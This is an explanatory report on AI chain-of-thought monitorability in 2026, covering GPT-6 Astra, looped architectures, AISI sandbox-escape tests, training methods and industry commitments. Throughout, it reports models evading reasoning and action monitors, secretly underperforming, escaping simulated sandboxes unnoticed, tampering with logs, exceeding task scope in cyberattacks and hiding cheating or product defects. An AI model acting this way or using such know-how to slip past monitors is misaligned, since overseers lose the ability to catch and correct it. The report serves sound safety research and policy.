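The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found something similar with a different method. In Astra's September system card, it estimated 30 minutes, for mathematics alone. AISI warned that this might be too high because Astra could have seen the problems or their answers in training. AISI also had little time for testing. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI's December estimate was about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 for any model it had tested before.

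The two estimates agree, but training-data contamination could have inflated both. The benchmarks in the *Think Fast* suite are also public, so Astra may have been trained on some of them. Contamination would have to be widespread, though, to explain gains on so many kinds of task.

Readers disagreed about how much danger 15 to 40 minutes implies. One argued that a person needs only a few minutes to wonder whether to escape and how to start looking for a way, and that an agent on a long task can repeat this as often as it likes. Another thought that even an hour was too short to plan a long project or evade good monitors, provided that AI companies were competent and Astra had tried its best on the tests. This reader doubted both conditions. OpenAI itself judged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming.

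### More control over the text

OpenAI also repeated its March test of how often models obey instructions about their written reasoning. Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessors, which alone would raise its average score, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Financial Express reports that in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

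Shorter reasoning therefore does not explain the rise. It had also begun before Astra, since Sol obeyed more than nine times as often as GPT-5.5. Nishimura-Gasparian warned in the spring that scores were climbing with each GPT-5 model, and that warning has proved more accurate than OpenAI's reassurance.

Following an instruction openly is different from deciding to hide something. But in tests by OpenAI and others, some models could show less in their reasoning when they knew someone was reading it. Any test in which the model doesn't know it is being monitored may therefore give too favorable a result.

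### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per forward pass. With recurrent depth, also known as looping, it runs some of them several times before it writes a token:

1. The first layers turn the text into vectors, as usual.
2. A block of middle layers updates these vectors.
3. The program sends the updated vectors back to the start of the block, and the same layers, with the same weights, process them again.
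4. After the last round, the remaining layers produce the probabilities for the next token.

If a network has a layers outside the block and b layers inside it, and runs the block r times, the number of sequential layer steps is:

steps per token = a + r × b

Suppose an 80-layer network repeats its middle 40 layers once. It takes 40 + 2 × 40 = 120 steps per token, though it still has 80 layers of weights. If it ran the whole stack twice, it would take 160 steps, and its opaque serial depth would double from 6,880 to 13,760 by Sheffield and colleagues' rule of thumb.

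Looping and written reasoning both help a model by letting results from its later layers return to earlier ones, but looping passes nothing readable between rounds.

Developers have a commercial reason to loop layers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a network of 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory and so costing less to run. In 2023, Roger expected the cost of training to keep networks under 2,000 layers until 2030. Looping only partly weakens that argument, because each extra round still takes computing time.

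Unlike Coconut, a looped network returns to text after every token. A few rounds of looping increase the number of unwritten steps by a small factor, so the model still needs a chain of thought for long calculations. This difference from Coconut would matter much less if the network looped hundreds of times.

### Alarm and corrections

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had developed the model partly with a technique that made it more capable but hid some of its reasoning. The report immediately alarmed safety specialists. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), Pachocki called the report confused. But he gave no details and did not deny that Astra used greater depth.

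He later said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted by Understanding AI. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the depth of computation from one token to the next had at most doubled in more than three years.

The statement corrected the most alarmed interpretation of the story, that Astra had stopped thinking in text. A factor of two is tiny compared with what writing adds, since 1,000 tokens of reasoning lengthen the chain of steps a thousandfold. But OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-4, and the statement would be true whether looping had doubled the depth or hardly changed it. The statement also doesn't limit later models. Safety researchers, including some then at OpenAI, were more worried that the company would loop more heavily once it had seen the benefits.

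A network's depth may also be a poor guide to how much reasoning it can do without a chain of thought. Understanding AI cites a test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without one were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable completed half of a set of tasks, Astra would complete about 90%. Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, so such a large gain suggests that it used its steps better as well as having more of them.

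### Capability, architecture or training?

OpenAI attributed the fall in monitorability to Astra's general ability. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused the fall, and noted that it accompanied Astra's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. Korbak, then at OpenAI, also attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence and said the company had put no direct pressure on the chain of thought.

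If that is right, the problem will be hard to fix, because every more capable model will have it. A developer could stop using a technique that caused the problem, but is unlikely to stop making models more capable. This explanation is also the most convenient one for OpenAI, because it would mean the company made no mistake.

The size of the change is an argument against that explanation. AISI's earlier models had reached 6 minutes at most, and *Think Fast* forecast that 7 minutes would not come before 2028. A gradual rise in ability should have produced a gradual rise in the horizon, unless Astra's general ability jumped just as sharply. Looping would explain a sudden change. It would help most on tasks whose steps depend on one another, and Astra did gain a great deal on those. But looping does not fit all the scores either, because Astra also gained 25 points on graduate-level science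 questions, which depend heavily on knowledge, and only 6 on Sudoku, which requires long chains of deduction.

In March, OpenAI found that controllability "quickly decreases" with more training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning should therefore have made Astra's reasoning harder to control. Control over the text improved instead, so something evidently outweighed or reversed this effect.

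In November, a team at OpenAI that included Pachocki addressed the dispute in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The researchers studied what affects how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it controls the one it writes. Better pretraining and some changes to the architecture increased unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

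These findings indicate that all four suspected causes can contribute, so there is less need to choose between them. They also qualify what OpenAI had said in September. Architecture may not have caused most of Astra's decline, but it can make models better at reasoning silently. The new result on reinforcement learning runs counter to the March one, but both could be true because the effect may depend on which tasks and rewards a developer uses. The clearest example in March was a small open model trained on mathematics, while the later study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

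The role of model-generated data is the least expected of these. A developer that avoids scoring the chain of thought can still change it by training on text from an earlier model, because the new model learns the earlier one's habits. OpenAI's rule against supervising the chain of thought would not prevent this.

The researchers called both their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. In some reported tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor, which agrees with Van Deventer and colleagues' comparison of open models. Even so, Pachocki's team concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more intelligent.

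### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

The pretraining result concerns perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text and gives each actual next token a probability p. Perplexity is calculated from the average over all the tokens:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

If a model gives four tokens in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. The average inside the brackets is the pretraining loss, which pretraining reduces.

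On 5 December, draganover (2026) gathered evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that models do more without a chain of thought when their base model (the model after pretraining only) has lower perplexity. Architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect.

Pretraining may explain the link. It scores the network on every token, and the network predicts each one in a single forward pass. When a document states a problem and then gives the answer without any working, the network can predict the answer only if it has memorized it or can compute it in its activations. Pretraining has therefore always rewarded silent reasoning, and a network with a lower loss may have learned to do more of it.

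Correlation across a few models can't establish this, because newer models differ from older ones in data, size and design as well as perplexity. Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently. But OpenAI's study of its own models points in the same direction. In December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also accepted that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally without showing it in the chain of thought, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

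Kaplan's main purpose was to argue that pretraining loss is a poor measure of overall ability. He compared OpenAI's published losses with a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 gained 15 to 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Much of that came from learning to use a long chain of thought. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points largely from better pretraining. An overseer can read some of the first kind of improvement, but may see little of the second.

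This also suggests why monitoring seemed to work well for so long. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all progress came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. From GPT-5.3 onward, perplexity improved quickly again. Researchers therefore developed and tested chain-of-thought monitoring during an unusual period, when models were getting better mainly by writing more. If developers now improve base models and reasoning at the same time, monitoring results from 2025 will be a poor guide to newer models.

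### The Institute's tests across developers

In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on AISI's tests of new models since May. It found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. The accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), notes that companies cannot yet guarantee how their agents will behave, and that one recent incident happened during AISI's own testing.

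The decline extended beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, 凤凰网 reports, and Kaplan said Claude Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning better than older Claude models did. AISI found that recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but it did not measure how often they do this without instructions.

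If reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on actions, so AISI also tested how well a monitor works when it sees only actions. It asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while the monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model AISI tested, which came from an unnamed developer.

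The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which made up 64% of the total. Counting those, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI ran these tests on a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The figures show what the model could do in a poorly protected environment, but they are weak evidence of how often it would try.

The same models often reasoned about whether they were being tested. Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. These remarks are useful evidence, available only because the models still write them down. They also make the other results harder to trust, since a model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

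### Long tasks still leave traces

The evidence is more encouraging for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning, but Korbak said the company had found no case of this on a task that required a chain of thought. OpenAI also asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems alongside its main task without the monitor noticing. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time.

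This result, from a far more capable model, is close to what Emmons and colleagues found with hard hints in 2025. The test is narrow, however, because the monitor was looking specifically for unrelated mathematics, which is easy to recognize. It would have more trouble detecting a plan if the written parts all looked like ordinary work, such as notes on files and results, and the short incriminating step stayed in the activations.

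AISI's results also suggest that monitoring works better on long tasks. Recent models still had difficulty keeping specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. The monitor caught almost every sandbox escape that needed the most complex actions, even without access to the reasoning. AISI concluded that monitoring remains useful where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, though it saw no sign that the trends would reverse on their own.

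Reasoning has stayed informative in less artificial settings too. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken monitoring of its internal work, but that their reasoning was still transparent when they did. METR found no evidence that agents had successfully falsified their reasoning. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Financial Express reports that Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of the task's limits, so an overseer reading it would have had grounds to stop the model.

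How long this lasts depends on how quickly tasks that now need written reasoning stop needing it. Even the reasoning that models still need to write may become less readable. The Stack reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". His company depends on the method more than most and had little to gain from saying so. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

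## 2026: attempts to keep reasoning in readable text

Lanham's 2022 plan required models whose answers depend on what they write. Developers later got some of this dependence as a side effect of training models to reason, and Astra showed how quickly they could lose it. Several researchers have tried to produce it deliberately by changing the network or adding a stage of training. Others want AI companies to promise not to remove it.

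### Making the network stop early

Lanham's simplest suggestion was to use a smaller network that writes at greater length. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia doubt that such a network can compete with larger ones. Reinforcement learning adds ability much less efficiently than pretraining does, so training a small model to match a large one takes far more computing. Some work, such as recalling a fact, also takes less computing inside a forward pass than in text.

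They propose keeping the large network but stopping it from using every layer on every token. An ordinary network runs all its layers even when the next token is obvious, and it can use the spare computation to prepare for tokens it will write later. Their version works as follows:

1. After every fifth layer, a small added component gives a probability of stopping there, and the program decides at random according to that probability.
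2. If the network stops, its activation vector passes unchanged through the remaining layers, and the network chooses a token from it.
3. A first stage of training teaches the network when stopping is harmless. The researchers check what each layer of the original model would have predicted, and make stopping more likely where that is close to the final prediction.
4. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and penalize the average number of layers used. The network should then do best by writing down intermediate results that it used to carry in its activations.

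Karthik and colleagues had finished only the first stage when they reported their results. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers, tried five settings on 50 GSM8K problems, and had GPT-5 rate the coherence of the text:

| Setting | Tokens that stopped early | Average saving in layers | Coherence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
| Most cautious | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
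| Cautious | 43% | 5.3% | 8.4 |
| Middle | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Eager | 49% | 8.1% | 5.5 |
| Most eager | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |

The middle setting, which the researchers chose for further work, saves fewer than two of the 28 layers. Saving about six layers made the text nearly incoherent. The researchers describe the loss of ability as minimal, but these ratings measure how the text reads, not how many answers were right.

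The results also do not show that any reasoning moved into the text. Karthik and colleagues acknowledge that a model could settle on an answer in its first layers and then write filler that only looks like reasoning. They plan to test for this by replacing parts of the chain of thought, much as Lanham's team did in 2023. The design also lets the model use its full depth on difficult tokens, so it does not reduce the maximum reasoning a model can do in a single pass. Its main attraction is commercial, because if the second stage works, the model will use less computing per token, which would give developers a reason unrelated to safety to adopt it.

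### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, left the network's design alone and added a stage of training. They rewarded mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output, and the program calculates how likely each output would have been after every one of the chains:

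reward = [ln(probability after its own chain) − ln(average probability after all the chains)] ÷ length of the output

Suppose a model writes four chains and one of them leads to the one-token answer "B". The probability of B is 0.8 after that chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three, so the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains were so vague that B had a probability of 0.3 after each, the reward would be 0.

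Anwar and colleagues capped the reward so that training would concentrate on the least informative chains of thought. They also penalized the model if its outputs after a given chain drifted from those it would originally have produced. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward by using a private code, such as starting with "Okay" whenever it was about to cheat.

This method differs from the penalty that taught OpenAI's model to hide its cheating in 2025, because no monitor takes part in training and nobody labels any behavior as bad. A model about to fake its test results gets more reward if it writes something that makes the faking predictable. Anwar and colleagues concede that a model could still learn to manipulate its reasoning, though training doesn't give it a particular monitor to evade.

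They tried the method on models whose reasoning had already become harder to monitor through training. One was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to keep its reasoning short. That training lowered a judge model's score for how complete and readable its reasoning was on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the new method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of exam questions and only 24% on competition mathematics. Some of the monitorability tax therefore seems avoidable.

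The other two models had learned concealment in training. The researchers trained one, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, to pass visible tests without alerting a monitor. They trained the other, a customer-support model also based on GPT-OSS-120B, on invented documents. These taught it to hide product defects, then described a monitor that would have it shut down if it gave itself away. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning.

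| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding model: other attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support model: denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support model: denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For the coding model, the share of all attempts that were undetected cheats fell from about 85% to 17%. Much of this drop came from better behavior, as the share of attempts with correct code rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The researchers swapped chains of thought between the old and new models and found that this rise came mainly from the new chains, and hardly at all from changes in how the model wrote code after a given chain. The training had therefore largely shifted the model toward honest reasoning it could already do. But a reward for informative text doesn't necessarily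 make a model behave better, and the same method might do less for a model with no honest alternative available.

### Informative reasoning can still omit the motive

A chain of thought can predict an answer perfectly without giving the real reason for it. Suppose a user suggests answer B in the prompt, which is the same for every chain being compared. A chain that gives scientific grounds for B makes B as predictable as one that gives the user's suggestion as the reason, so both earn the same reward. The formula therefore doesn't discourage leaving out the user's influence, which is the omission Turpin found in 2023.

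Anwar and colleagues wanted reasoning that helps a monitor predict what a model will do, a goal they call weaker than complete faithfulness. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), they showed that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may fail to extract it. The method is therefore better suited to catching acts, such as faked tests, than motives, such as flattery.

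They also measured how often a chain contained a passage that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer. For the model with shortened reasoning, the share of such chains rose from 37% to at most 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training a version without shortened reasoning made its chains up to 60% longer, increasing token use. All these experiments used either models that the researchers had deliberately damaged or small to medium-sized open models. Nobody has yet shown that the gains would survive later training or carry over to a leading agent.

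### When graders see the reasoning by accident

The simplest way to protect readable reasoning is to hide it from graders, but Anthropic's experience shows that this is harder than it sounds. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases the code included preference models, which predict which responses people would prefer. The error affected computer-use tasks, office tasks and a few science and mathematics environments, and it had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

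Anthropic did not know whether this had significantly changed the model's reasoning. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. For runs with long chains of thought, the success rate had risen from about 0% to about 3.8%. But on mathematics problems, the model did just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so its wording there held no hidden useful information. Anthropic also identified an indirect influence unrelated to the error. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

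The problem turned out to be more widespread. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's August estimates of the share of training episodes affected: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and under 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had repeatedly believed it had removed almost all the leaks and then found more. According to thezvi, Anthropic now thought, citing SHADE-Arena, that the leaks had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, but it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. It is uncertain whether the leaks were the cause, because a more capable model might have done better on SHADE-Arena anyway.

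It is unclear from other experiments how much damage to expect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models under such pressure learned to hide their reasoning in some studies and kept it readable in others.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic could have caught the April error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what its reward code received. The error affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of that size would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would almost never catch an earlier leak in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For rarer leaks, Redwood suggests a program that alters only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

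Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that these accidents were not the main cause. He thought Claude's thinking and output are not sharply separated, so training on the output also changes the thinking. If he is right, preventing every such accident would not bring back the missing reasoning. OpenAI's experience also suggests this, since Redwood praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, and Astra still became harder to monitor.

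### Promises about architecture

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, "all else equal", prefer not to train reasoning to look nice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum as an industry body, so its recommendations have some standing as shared norms. But the second recommendation applies only when all else is equal, which is seldom the case when a technique makes a model cheaper or more capable.

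The dispute over Astra showed that such a norm settles little. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and his critics were now arguing over a warning they had written together, in the 2025 position paper. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to measure and publish how monitorable their models are and to weigh this in their decisions, but had set no minimum standard. OpenAI could therefore report that Astra was harder to monitor and still release it. Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that some researchers think no company should weaken monitoring at all for the sake of performance.

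*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that competition may drive developers toward more efficient designs that nobody can monitor, and offers a framework for deciding when developers need to coordinate. Suppose two companies agree not to let their models reason at length in activations. A company that breaks the agreement immediately gets a better or cheaper model, while everyone bears the loss of safety. Since companies keep their designs secret, the other company may not find out.

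Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) tries to deal with the secrecy. It asks companies to do the following:

- Report the opaque serial depth of their strongest models, including internal ones at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside evaluator could verify the figures by interviewing staff, without seeing the designs.
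- Let outside experts review the evidence on monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and run their own experiments.
- Publish a policy on designs that allow more unwritten reasoning, including how the company will weigh performance against monitorability.

Depth alone would be a poor warning sign, as Astra's modest reported depth showed. Redwood also suggests checking whether a new method improves a model's abilities without a chain of thought by more than the model's overall progress would predict. Astra would have been much more likely to fail this check than one based on depth alone.

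In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, proposed a test instead of a ban on designs. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after researchers had done their best to bring out that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. A company that failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement that companies shouldn't deploy models that fail.

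One respondent favored a direct promise not to train models that reason in activations, arguing that by the time anyone can run Hubinger's test, a company has spent heavily on the model and its staff badly want to release it, so they will tend to resolve every ambiguity about the test in favor of deployment. Sabotage tests also cover only behavior that someone thought to look for. The evidence may also come too late, because a new design might at first make little difference to unwritten reasoning but speed up its growth. The effect would then become clear only after several generations of models, when the company depends on the design. Hubinger answered that clear evidence against a technique makes it easier to get the technique dropped.

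The reply's author suggested adopting both kinds of commitment, which seems right because they fail in different ways. A rule about architecture is easier to write precisely, but it would not have stopped the part of Astra's change that came from better pretraining. Hubinger's test would count unwritten reasoning from any source, but it depends on people interpreting it honestly under pressure. Another commenter disputed Hubinger's premise that audits and monitors would still catch a model attempting sophisticated sabotage, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently failed to monitor their systems adequately.

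### The Institute's other levers

In *Loss of Oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute's May report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities, and identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in activations will become dominant.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on, preserve them when designing systems, and invest in other methods in case they fail. Tracking matters because, as UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains, developers don't routinely measure many of these properties, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

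Keeping reasoning readable involves more than the chain of thought, because today's agents also keep their memories and exchange messages in text. Taylor and colleagues warn that future agents may store memories as vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions. An overseer might then be able to read each step but not what the agent had learned.

Many of the experts thought that one alternative, training models to be honest and forthcoming, could become central to oversight as models need to write down less of their reasoning. They disagreed about whether such training would carry over to real use, because a model might cooperate only when it predicts that someone will check.

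### Should researchers read the activations instead?

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, doubts that keeping reasoning in text is a sound goal. At a July 2026 workshop on monitoring, some participants wanted models to do all their thinking in writing, and a few advocated banning recurrent designs. Potts thinks full externalization is unattainable, because the network does a great deal of computation to process the prompt before it writes anything, and each later forward pass does far more than its one token can express. He also expects companies to favor ability over transparency if they have to choose. He would therefore put more effort into reading internal states. He acknowledges that this is what one would expect an interpretability researcher to say, and he has little confidence that existing tools are good enough.

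His first point is correct, and it defeats any plan that needs a complete record. It is a weaker objection to Roger's 2023 aim, which was only that a model should have to write down part of any long and dangerous plan. An overseer with that aim can tolerate a lot of unwritten computation as long as it stays short.

The other reply is that reading the reasoning and examining activations work better together. The Frontier Model Forum describes reading the reasoning as one layer of defense that complements others. Taylor and colleagues call methods that examine activations a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Companies have begun using the simplest of these methods, linear probes, which detect a pattern in the activations that correlates with some property of the output.

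Anwar and colleagues' results support both sides. They had two language models read partial chains of thought and predict whether the response would be safe, while a linear probe made the same prediction from the activations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the probe scored 71% and the better reader 64%, against 50% for guessing. After the new training, the probe scored 80% and the reader 75%. The probe was also ahead on the other two sets, which favors Potts. But training the model to write more informatively also made its activations easier to read. A probe also needs labelled examples of the behavior it looks for, while someone reading plain text can notice a kind of cheating that nobody had thought to label.
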